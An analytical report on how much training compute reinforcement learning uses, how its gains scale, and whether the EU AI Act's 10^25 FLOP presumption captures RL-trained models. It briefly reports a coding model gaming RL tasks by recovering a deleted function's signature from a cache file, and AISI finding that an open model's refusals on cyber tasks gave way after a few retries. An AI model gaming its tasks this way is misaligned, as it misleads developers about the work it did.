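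Some new models have only a small RL share. Post-training took about 0.6% of the FLOP for EngGPT2, and most of that was not RL in the sense of practising on scored tasks. Ciarfaglia and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better of two answers. The whole project cost about €500,000. A company building a base model on a small budget has less reason to copy the leading labs' mix of training compute, particularly if it can fine-tune on reasoning examples from stronger models.

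| Model | Reported size or scale-up | Unit | Compared with pretraining | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | No absolute figure | FLOP | Under 10% of GPT-4o | Estimate by Google DeepMind and Epoch AI writers |
| OpenAI o3 | 10 times o1 | Not explained | At most about equal, if the o1 estimate holds | OpenAI's chart, interpreted by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 | FLOP | About 20% | Estimate by Epoch AI |
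| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Cost | About 5% | DeepSeek |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours, or about 10^23 FLOP | GPU-hours, converted to FLOP | Under 1% | Nvidia's hours, converted by Epoch AI |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 | FLOP | Under 0.01% | Microsoft's step counts, converted by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | More than 10 times earlier runs | Not stated | "At pretraining scale" | xAI |
| GPT-5 | Total probably below GPT-4.5 | FLOP | No RL figure | Estimate by Epoch AI |
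| Composer 1.5 | RL 20 times Composer 1 | Not stated | Over 100%, for all post-training | Cursor |
| Composer 2 | Base about a quarter of the total | Not stated | About 300%, including continued pretraining | Cursor employee, quoted by The Indian Express |
| Composer 2.5 | Base about 15% of the total | Not stated | About 570%, including continued pretraining | Cursor |
| EngGPT2 | 3.6 × 10^20, mostly without RL | FLOP | About 0.6% of the total | Ciarfaglia and colleagues |

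### Epoch AI's extrapolation against what followed

In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated from o1 and o3 that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. The total compute of the largest training runs, which had already passed 10^26 FLOP, was growing about fourfold a year. If both trends continued, RL compute would match that of the largest runs within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow to the pace of total compute. In September, Epoch AI repeated the point and judged that tenfold growth every four months could not last much more than another year.

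If a developer's RL compute equals 1% of its pretraining compute, multiplying RL by ten adds only 9% to total training compute. Once the two are equal, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A company can manage the first increase by moving some chips from one project to another, but the second needs several times as many chips or a much longer run.

Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1 in January 2025, the projected tenfold growth every four months would have brought RL runs to 6 × 10^25 FLOP in September 2025 and 6 × 10^26 in January 2026. If Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, is taken as the largest training run, and the largest run grows fivefold a year, RL runs would match it in February 2026 at a little above 10^27 FLOP. If R1 instead used 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more in line with the cost that DeepSeek published, this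 would happen about six months later.

The first half of the prediction, that RL would catch up with pretraining, has held up fairly well for some developers. Grok 4 may have reached parity in chip time two months after Epoch AI published its essay. Nine months after the essay, Cursor reported using more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain its base model. The twentyfold increase from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 in a few months was at least as fast as Epoch AI's trend.

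There is much weaker evidence that RL runs have reached the size of the largest training runs. No figure in the table puts an RL run near 10^27 FLOP. If RL made up half of Epoch AI's total for Grok 4, it used at most about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps a fifth of that if the chips worked at typical RL utilisation. If the Kimi base took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 used about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a thirtieth of Epoch AI's total for Grok 4.

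Cursor's compute growth also seems to have slowed once RL dominated the budget, as Epoch AI expected. Compute increased 1.9-fold in the two months from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5, while the trend would have produced a 3.2-fold increase. But this is one company, and its figures are rounded percentages that mix RL with continued pretraining. The slower increase might also reflect a choice to release sooner.

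Epoch AI listed a shortage of suitable problems as one thing that might stop RL from growing, and Cursor's experience supports that concern. Cursor created some synthetic tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it until the tests passed. The model sometimes found a way around the work, in one case by recovering a deleted function's signature, which describes its inputs and outputs, from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring, but more tasks mean more loopholes to find, so developers may not be able to expand useful RL as quickly as they can buy chips.

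Growth in pretraining could bring the RL share down again. Epoch AI predicted that total training compute would return to its earlier trend and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5, though the increase could come from pretraining, RL or both. SemiAnalysis asserts that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, and Cursor has started to pretrain its own model. In 2024 and 2025, extra compute brought larger gains in RL than in pretraining because developers had barely used RL. When the two use similar amounts of compute, a company has to compare the gains from adding more to each, and the best split may differ between a coding assistant and a general chatbot.

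### How little closed developers disclose

The developers with the largest RL runs publish the least about them. The chart available for o3 has an unexplained axis. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures training compute for its reasoning models, and that the total could include failed runs and experiments as well as the final run. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that when xAI launched Grok 4, it had not yet published a model card, which usually describes a model and its tests. Cursor gives percentages, but they combine RL with other training.

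Nvidia, Microsoft and Engineering Group published enough for others to estimate how much compute their models used after pretraining, which was about 10^23 FLOP or less for all three. The best data therefore come from the smallest runs and are a poor basis for estimating the RL share of the most capable models, where a plausible range runs from a few percent to well over half.

The figures that closed developers publish are probably skewed high. A company has a commercial reason to announce that it used twenty times as much compute for RL, and no reason to announce that RL took 3% of its compute, so developers whose RL stayed small will mostly be missing from a list of announcements. The dates can also mislead, because a company announces a run weeks or months afterward, when it may already have a larger one under way. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI held back what it called its largest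 planned RL run, but outsiders cannot place it on Epoch AI's curve without its size in FLOP.

Epoch AI's mistake over R1 suggests how far off outside estimates can be when a developer releases the weights and a detailed paper but not the number of tokens. For closed models, outsiders don't even know the number of active parameters. A developer could show how large the RL share was for its own model by publishing that number and the number of tokens it pretrained on, generated during RL and trained on during RL.

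## How much capability reinforcement learning buys per unit of compute

Thresholds on total compute are weakest when a small RL run adds a lot of capability. The first reasoning models looked like examples of this, and their scores are still the main evidence that RL needs little compute to improve a model substantially. There is much weaker evidence that larger runs add as much capability per unit of compute.

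### Large gains from small runs

The joint essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting). GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The writers think the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

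The scores are public, but the base model and the compute are guesses. If o1 had a better base model, part of the improvement came from pretraining. o1-high also had extra training and spends much more compute on each answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a cleaner case because DeepSeek published the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and trained it with RL alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model solved about 10% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems at the start of RL and 71% after 8,000 steps. The essay puts the RL at a fifth of pretraining compute, which is probably several times too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. That percentage must be a share of chip time, since it implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours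 for pretraining, close to what DeepSeek's $6 million would buy at $2 per hour. If the chips ran at 10% utilisation in RL and 30% in pretraining, RL used about 1.25% as many FLOP as pretraining.

R1-Zero gained 61 points from reinforcement learning that used somewhere between 1% and 4% as much compute as its pretraining. Its answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during the run, so each attempt took much more compute at the end than at the start.

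*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that a model without reasoning training would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME. A regulator could use that figure to weight RL operations. Each would count as 90 pretraining operations if RL took a tenth of pretraining compute, and as 900 if it took a hundredth. However, both weights are based only on mathematics and science benchmarks, and they include the whole effect of the reasoning model's longer answers as part of RL's contribution.

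### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives a much less favorable estimate, based on OpenAI's data. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used in RL training and the other against the compute used to answer. Both charts showed compute on a logarithmic scale and covered about a hundredfold increase in it.

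Over that range, more RL training raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while more compute at answering time raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is therefore about half as steep. At that slope, a developer would need 10,000 times as much RL compute to go from 20% to 80%, while a user could get the same improvement with 100 times as much compute per answer.

Ord also uses a longer series, from the o3 launch chart. The score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3. That is 15 or 16 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as in the first chart. Ord also finds that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which fits the rule that ten times the RL compute is worth about three times the answering compute.

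GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. Ord takes this as a sign that GPT-5 was trained with ten times as much RL as o3. This is the weakest of his checks because OpenAI has not published the amount, and the comparison can't both supply that figure and confirm the rule.

Ord also compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one from board-game experiments, suggest that getting the same gain by using more compute per answer would take about 1,000 times more. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation would take a million times more RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess. It multiplies one rough rule by another, so a small error in either would change the answer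 by a factor of ten or more.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL adds only about 9% to total training compute, and the model then needs a third as many tokens for the same result. In November 2025 Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. He expected it to grow perhaps another 10- to 100-fold before further gains became expensive.

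### One bit per attempt

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord argues that RL's returns are poor because it gives a model very little information to learn from. One bit of information settles a question with two equally likely answers, and picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

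In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt, and only after it has finished. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about a thirty-thousandth of what pretraining supplies. For software tasks that take a million tokens, pretraining supplies millions of times more information per token.

The model gets the maximum of one bit per score only when it succeeds on half of its attempts. When it succeeds on a quarter of them, as in the earlier example of four right answers in sixteen, each score carries about 0.8 bits. At a success rate of 1%, each score carries about 0.08 bits.

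Ord cautions against relying too heavily on these figures. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and in pretraining it may learn less. Developers can sometimes award partial credit in reinforcement learning, which gives the model more information. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always useful, whereas much of the internet text in pretraining is of very little use.

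RL's lower efficiency per operation can explain the shallow slope of its curve only if the gap with pretraining widens as training goes on. If every RL operation taught the model a ten-thousandth as much as a pretraining operation, the RL curve on a logarithmic chart would sit further to the right but climb just as steeply.

Lengthening answers could explain a substantial part, but not all, of the shortfall against pretraining that Ord describes. In R1-Zero's run, the average answer length rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The total number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute adds half as much capability as it would if answer length stayed constant. A developer could avoid some of this shortfall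 by keeping answers short.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most direct reply. It accepts that users can often get more from extra compute per answer than developers can from extra RL, at least on tasks the model can already solve, but it disputes the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on slopes estimated from a few points on charts without absolute numbers. Ord found a version of the o1 charts with relative labels, which confirms the hundredfold range, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many operations the axis starts from.

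The other objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which a recipe called ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget. Epoch AI thinks later, unpublished improvements have probably raised the returns, largely through better and more varied tasks. This is plausible but is a guess about what happened inside the companies.

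OpenAI's later models do show a large improvement, though not necessarily from RL alone. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, o4-mini scored roughly 27% in April 2025 using about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. By Ord's rule, cutting tokens by a factor of 8.6 through RL alone would take about 74 times as much RL compute. OpenAI could have used that much, found better methods, or started from a stronger base model. The cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token was almost three times as expensive, which is consistent with a larger model.

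Even if Epoch AI is right about the slope, the returns still diminish. If better algorithms have doubled the slope, for example, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times as much. Developers would gain more from each tenfold increase, but each one would still require ten times as much compute as the one before.

### How the cheap start and the poor scaling fit together

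The early gains and Ord's slopes come from two parts of the same curve. If capability rises with the logarithm of RL compute, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Increasing RL from 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute then adds as many points as increasing it from 1% to 100%, but the first increase takes extra compute equal to about 1% of pretraining and the second takes 99%.

The table below is idealised. It takes the rise from 26% to 88% from the o3 chart and assumes that RL compute grew from 0.01% to 100% of pretraining compute over that range, which nobody has established for o3.

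| RL compute relative to pretraining | Score in the example | Share of the whole gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 26% | None |
| 0.1% | 42% | 25% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 73% | 75% |
| 33% | 81% | 88% |
| 100% | 88% | 100% |

In this example, a test triggered only when RL compute passes a third of pretraining compute would miss 88% of the improvement. The gain from each additional RL operation is inversely proportional to the number already used. An operation adds 100 times as much when RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute as when the two are equal, so no fixed weight on RL compute could be right in both cases.

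However, a logarithmic law can at best hold over a limited range of RL compute. It implies that the score falls without limit as compute shrinks towards zero and passes 100% when compute is large enough.

### What measured curves look like

Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how performance changes over an RL run. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps they gave it 1,000 problems that they had held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted the average pass rate with this curve:

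gain so far = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau.

Khatri and colleagues used a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run to forecast its performance up to 100,000, and the run followed the forecast closely. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why the gains level off. In its simplified model of GRPO training, the plateau is the point where training settles.

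This S-curve rises over a much narrower range of compute than the straight lines on OpenAI's charts. In one set of experiments, ScaleRL had a B of about 2. With that value, a run achieves 10% of its total gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid, so most of the improvement comes within a ninefold increase in compute. OpenAI's score rose steadily over a 10,000-fold range.

These findings could be compatible, because OpenAI's developers may have changed the recipe or the tasks as they scaled up. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the ceiling, including larger batches and longer answers. Just using higher-precision numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, while three identical runs differed by only about two points either way. A company that kept changing its tasks and methods could produce a series of S-curves that together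 look like a straight line. OpenAI has not published enough to check this.

The S-curve also makes the 0.01%-to-1% example depend on where C_mid lies:

| C_mid relative to pretraining compute | Share of the eventual gain from 0.01% to 1% | Share from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 98% |

The equal split is therefore correct only if the halfway point is near 1%. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and did not relate it to pretraining, so their curves can't show whether it is. They also began most of their fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours because the very early part of a run was erratic, so those fits leave out the RL that takes the least compute.

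R1-Zero's score rose from 10% to 71%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the halfway point between its starting score and its ceiling was at most 55%. If its curve had this shape, C_mid was lower than the 1% to 4% of pretraining compute that DeepSeek spent. So for competition mathematics on a strong base model, most of the gain came early. C_mid could be much higher for other subjects.

### Measuring both stages in FLOP

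Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and RL together and measured the compute for both in FLOP. They used chess because doing this with large language models would be prohibitively expensive. They pretrained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on the moves of human games and fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play. They then ran RL on puzzles, where the model scored 1 for finding every correct move and 0 otherwise.

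Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt by a roughly constant amount. This supports the logarithmic rule over part of its range, but Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line because most of their runs were too short to reach a plateau. On easier puzzles, where the stronger models were approaching a plateau, the gains per tenfold increase shrank.

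They then estimated how a developer should split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% of total compute as the budget grew. Extrapolating from their fitted law, they put the best share at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, which equal 25% and 39% of pretraining compute.

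Ord's figures imply a similar split. If both kinds of compute give logarithmic gains, the best split gives each stage a share in proportion to the gain from a tenfold increase in its compute. Ord estimates that one tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds as much capability as three tenfold increases in RL compute, which would put RL at a quarter of the total. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the chess models used at most about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the EU's threshold. Neither calculation counts the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

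The optimum also applies only to a developer that can do either pretraining or RL and wants a single skill that both improve. Cursor's much larger RL share may make sense if pretraining text doesn't contain the practice a coding agent needs.

Song and colleagues show that the order of training also matters. They compared the usual sequence of stages with a schedule that mixes them, counting all compute from pretraining through RL. Their 124-million-parameter model was trained on 20 billion tokens of general text and a smaller set of worked reasoning puzzles, then on new puzzles with RL. Mixing gave higher accuracy at the largest and smallest budgets, while the usual sequence did better in between. On puzzles larger than any in training, mixing did better at almost every budget.

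The model with the best accuracy before RL was not always the best afterwards. On the basic puzzles, the usual sequence produced higher scores before RL, but the best mixed models then overtook it. The capability gained per RL operation therefore depends partly on choices that neither the compute total nor the pre-RL score reflects. Song and colleagues do not offer a predictive scaling law, and their experiments are small.

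### Gains that depend on a strong base model

In all of these results, RL is compute-efficient only after good pretraining. In the chess experiments, the loss after pretraining closely predicted the score after RL, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL. Starting RL early on a weakly pretrained model did not help, because the extra RL could not make up for the lack of pretraining.

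Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and started RL from 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Later starting points gave higher scores after RL and steeper gains during it.

Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. It outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute. A company that already has the larger model saves this compute, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to produce that model.

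Total training compute still helps predict capability when the RL run is small. A modest RL run should add more to a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP than to one pretrained with 10^23. Total compute is much less useful for distinguishing a strong base model from the same model after RL.

### Gains that need longer answers

Some of the capability gained from RL appears only when the model generates long answers. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from Sonnet 3.6. With the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of the improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

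Khatri and colleagues saw something similar during training. When they raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model learned more slowly at first but eventually performed better.

A regulator would be wrong to subtract this part of the gain. The older model could not have made the same use of 30 times as many tokens, so RL did create the ability. But using it costs money every time, which limits how many people can use it and how often. A training threshold can't account for that limit, which may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar range in benchmark prices. At those rates, a thirtyfold increase in cost would be offset in roughly one and a half to two years.

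Ruiloba Portilla calculates a much faster fall, with a median of 73-fold a year, from the cost of running a set of Artificial Analysis benchmarks. The estimate depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI warns that benchmark prices may overstate the trend, because distilled models do particularly well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, questions whether longer answers always count against RL, since larger tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. On that view, the compute used to answer explains a gain only if its cost has risen relative to what a human would charge for the same task. A second Redwood Research analysis applies this comparison to data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and argues that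 Ord's method overestimates the hourly cost of AI agents.

Ruiloba Portilla plotted scores against tokens for models in several ranges of training compute and also found that, in every release period, scores eventually stopped rising with more tokens. Models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models at around 10^24 FLOP needed about 1.6 million tokens, while those at around 10^25 needed about 111,000, or about 14 times fewer. These comparisons mix models of different ages and count all training compute together, so they can't isolate the effect of RL.

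### Gains confined to the trained tasks

Ord hypothesizes that RL deepens models' abilities in the areas it trains without broadening them much. DeepMind's early systems learned to play single Atari games far better than people, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to test. Ord therefore thinks progress on the benchmarks that companies train for may be a weaker sign of progress on other tasks than it was with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

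Khatri and colleagues found that their model's gains usually carried over to AIME 2024, which was not in the training set but, like the training problems, is competition mathematics. With small batches, though, scores on such tests stopped rising while scores on problems like those in training kept improving.

In a second experiment by Song and colleagues, RL on mathematics after the usual training stages made a 760-million-parameter model worse at predicting the general text it had trained on earlier. Mixing some of that text into RL prevented this, mostly without making the model worse at mathematics, though coding accuracy fell as the share of general text increased.

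RL can also make a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. In the chess experiments, it raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but for all except the smallest model it barely changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out a correct move the model had almost never chosen, and sometimes reinforced a wrong one. A user who can check answers and try many times would therefore gain less from RL than first-attempt scores suggest.

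These researchers tested mathematics, code, chess and logic puzzles, so their results don't show how much training in those subjects improves a model's ability to help with, say, a biological weapon. If little carries over, a developer would have to train on the dangerous subject directly. Each new subject would also start on the steep part of the curve, where a little compute brings a large gain. In the idealised example, a developer that used 1% of its pretraining compute on each of ten unrelated subjects, or 10% in total, would reach 57% in all of them. Using the same 10% on a single subject would bring that one to 73% and leave the other nine where they started.

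## Whether the EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption catches models strengthened by reinforcement learning

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its stricter tier once its developer has trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under recital 111, RL compute counts toward that total regardless of how much it improves the model. For a developer that trains its own models, RL takes a model over the threshold only if the pretraining run or the RL run is large.

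### What reinforcement learning does to the total

A model pretrained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the 10^25 threshold once RL uses more than 4 × 10^24, two thirds of the pretraining compute. If a model is pretrained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and RL adds a fifth of that, the total is 3.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold however capable the model has become. That model would need 7 × 10^24 FLOP of RL, more than twice its pretraining compute, to reach 10^25.

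| Pretraining (10^24 FLOP) | Total with RL at 5% of pretraining | At 20% | At 67% | At 100% | RL needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5 | 6 | 233% |
| 6 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 10 | 12 | 67% |
| 9 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 15 | 18 | 11% |

These percentages are ratios of FLOP, but announcements often compare chip time. If chips ran at 10% utilisation in RL and 30% in pretraining, a developer that split chip time equally between the two would bring the 6 × 10^24 FLOP model to only 8 × 10^24, still under the threshold. The model would cross it only after RL had used twice as much chip time as pretraining.

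A total of 8 × 10^24 is also close enough to the threshold for counting errors to matter. Given the Commission's 30% error margin, a developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 10^25.

Repeated RL runs on one base model add up, because the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a developer pretrains with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then improves the model with five successive RL runs of 10^24 FLOP, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold, although each RL run used only a sixth of the pretraining compute. The Commission's guidelines are less clear about a developer that starts each run from the original base model. All five runs would belong to one model's lifecycle, but only the latest would have contributed to the version on sale.

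### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-documented example of a strong reasoning model far below the threshold. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage took another 6 × 10^23, which brings the total to 3.6 × 10^24. DeepSeek's published cost implies 10^23 or less for RL, which gives a total of about 3.1 × 10^24.

The choice between those estimates matters a great deal for measuring how much capability RL adds, but it doesn't change the legal result. For R1's total compute to reach 10^25 FLOP, its RL compute would have had to be about 12 times Epoch AI's figure, or at least 70 times the figure implied by DeepSeek's cost. Even if everything after pretraining, including fine-tuning and synthetic data, had used as much compute as pretraining itself, the total would have been 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

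Whether this counts as a miss depends on how R1 compared with the leading models of January 2025. R1-Zero, R1's RL-only counterpart, solved 71% of the AIME 2024 problems. OpenAI's curves for o1 end at 66% and 80%, so R1-Zero was in the same range as a leading model on this test. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that a model without reasoning training needs about ten times the compute to match one with it. By that estimate, R1 would match an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold.

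That estimate covers only mathematics and science tests, and R1 may have gained much less elsewhere. A gain equivalent to a 3.3-fold increase in pretraining compute would have been enough to match a model at 10^25 FLOP, so the conclusion would hold even if the gain were somewhat smaller than estimated, but not in subjects where RL barely helped.

DeepSeek didn't escape any duty at the time, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

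### The leading open-weight models of 2026

By 2026, the open-weight models to compare with the threshold were DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 series and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures how far such models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and uses two kinds of test.

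The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, at four difficulty levels from technical non-expert to expert. Each model had five attempts per task. The second is a set of simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish without help. In the one AISI describes in detail, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

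| Open-weight model | Short cyber tasks | Simulated network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, though it was 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them, and it warns against applying the result to abilities other than cyber ones. It also treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them.

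Kimi K3 came later. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested it on offensive cyber tasks and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models. AISI's July comparison does not include Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

Tests of this kind can't show whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and AISI does not estimate training compute. Among the small models in the Commission's examples, the most heavily trained processed 36 trillion tokens. Under the architecture formula, a model trained on that many tokens needs about 46 billion active parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP on pretraining alone.

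Pretraining a model with 32 billion active parameters, as in Kimi K2.5, on the same 36 trillion tokens would use 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. To cross the threshold, its developer would then have to generate and train on about 12 trillion tokens in RL, or 60 million rollouts of 200,000 tokens each. Cursor's reported ratios of RL to pretraining suggest that such a large run is now plausible. RL compute could therefore determine whether an open-weight model of this size crosses the threshold, which it could not do for R1.

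Epoch AI found that the largest training runs had passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025 and were growing about fourfold a year. If compute alone determined ability, an open model that trailed a closed one by 4 to 7 months would have used 1.6 to 2.2 times less compute. An open model that far behind a 10^26 FLOP closed model would have used at least 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU's threshold.

So either GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro used that much compute and the presumption easily covers them, or they used much less and got their ability in some other way. If GLM-5.2's total were 7 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have caught up with a 10^26 model on a fourteenth of the compute. But the closed models in AISI's comparison may have used less than 10^26, since AISI doesn't give Anthropic's totals, and cyber ability may not follow general ability closely. This argument is therefore only suggestive, but a reliable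 compute figure for these models would settle much of the question.

### What counts as a miss in law

The Act puts a model in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them, so a model below that threshold can still belong in the tier.

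The Commission can specify which benchmarks show high-impact capabilities. Until it does, the guidelines require a provider to notify the Commission only when it crosses one of two compute thresholds. One is the 10^25 presumption, and the other applies to companies that modify a model already in the systemic-risk tier. A developer whose model matches the leading models after 4 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no official test for establishing this and no requirement to report it.

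The level that counts as high-impact capability will also change as models improve, according to the European Commission. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 came out in June and performed close to the level of a model from February. Judged on cyber alone, it did not match the most advanced models, so leaving it out of the stricter tier would be consistent with the Act even if its total compute was far below 10^25.

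That suits a threshold meant to pick out the leading models of the day, but it fits badly if the concern is what a model can be used for. The cyber skills that made a closed model one of the most advanced in February are no less dangerous in June, and an open-weight release lets anyone strip out the safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and that a few retries got past the refusals. A network attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices.

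### Designation, contestation and changes to the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for the stricter tier, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must conclude that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Since impact counts as well as capability, the Commission could designate a widely used open-weight model that is some months behind the leaders.

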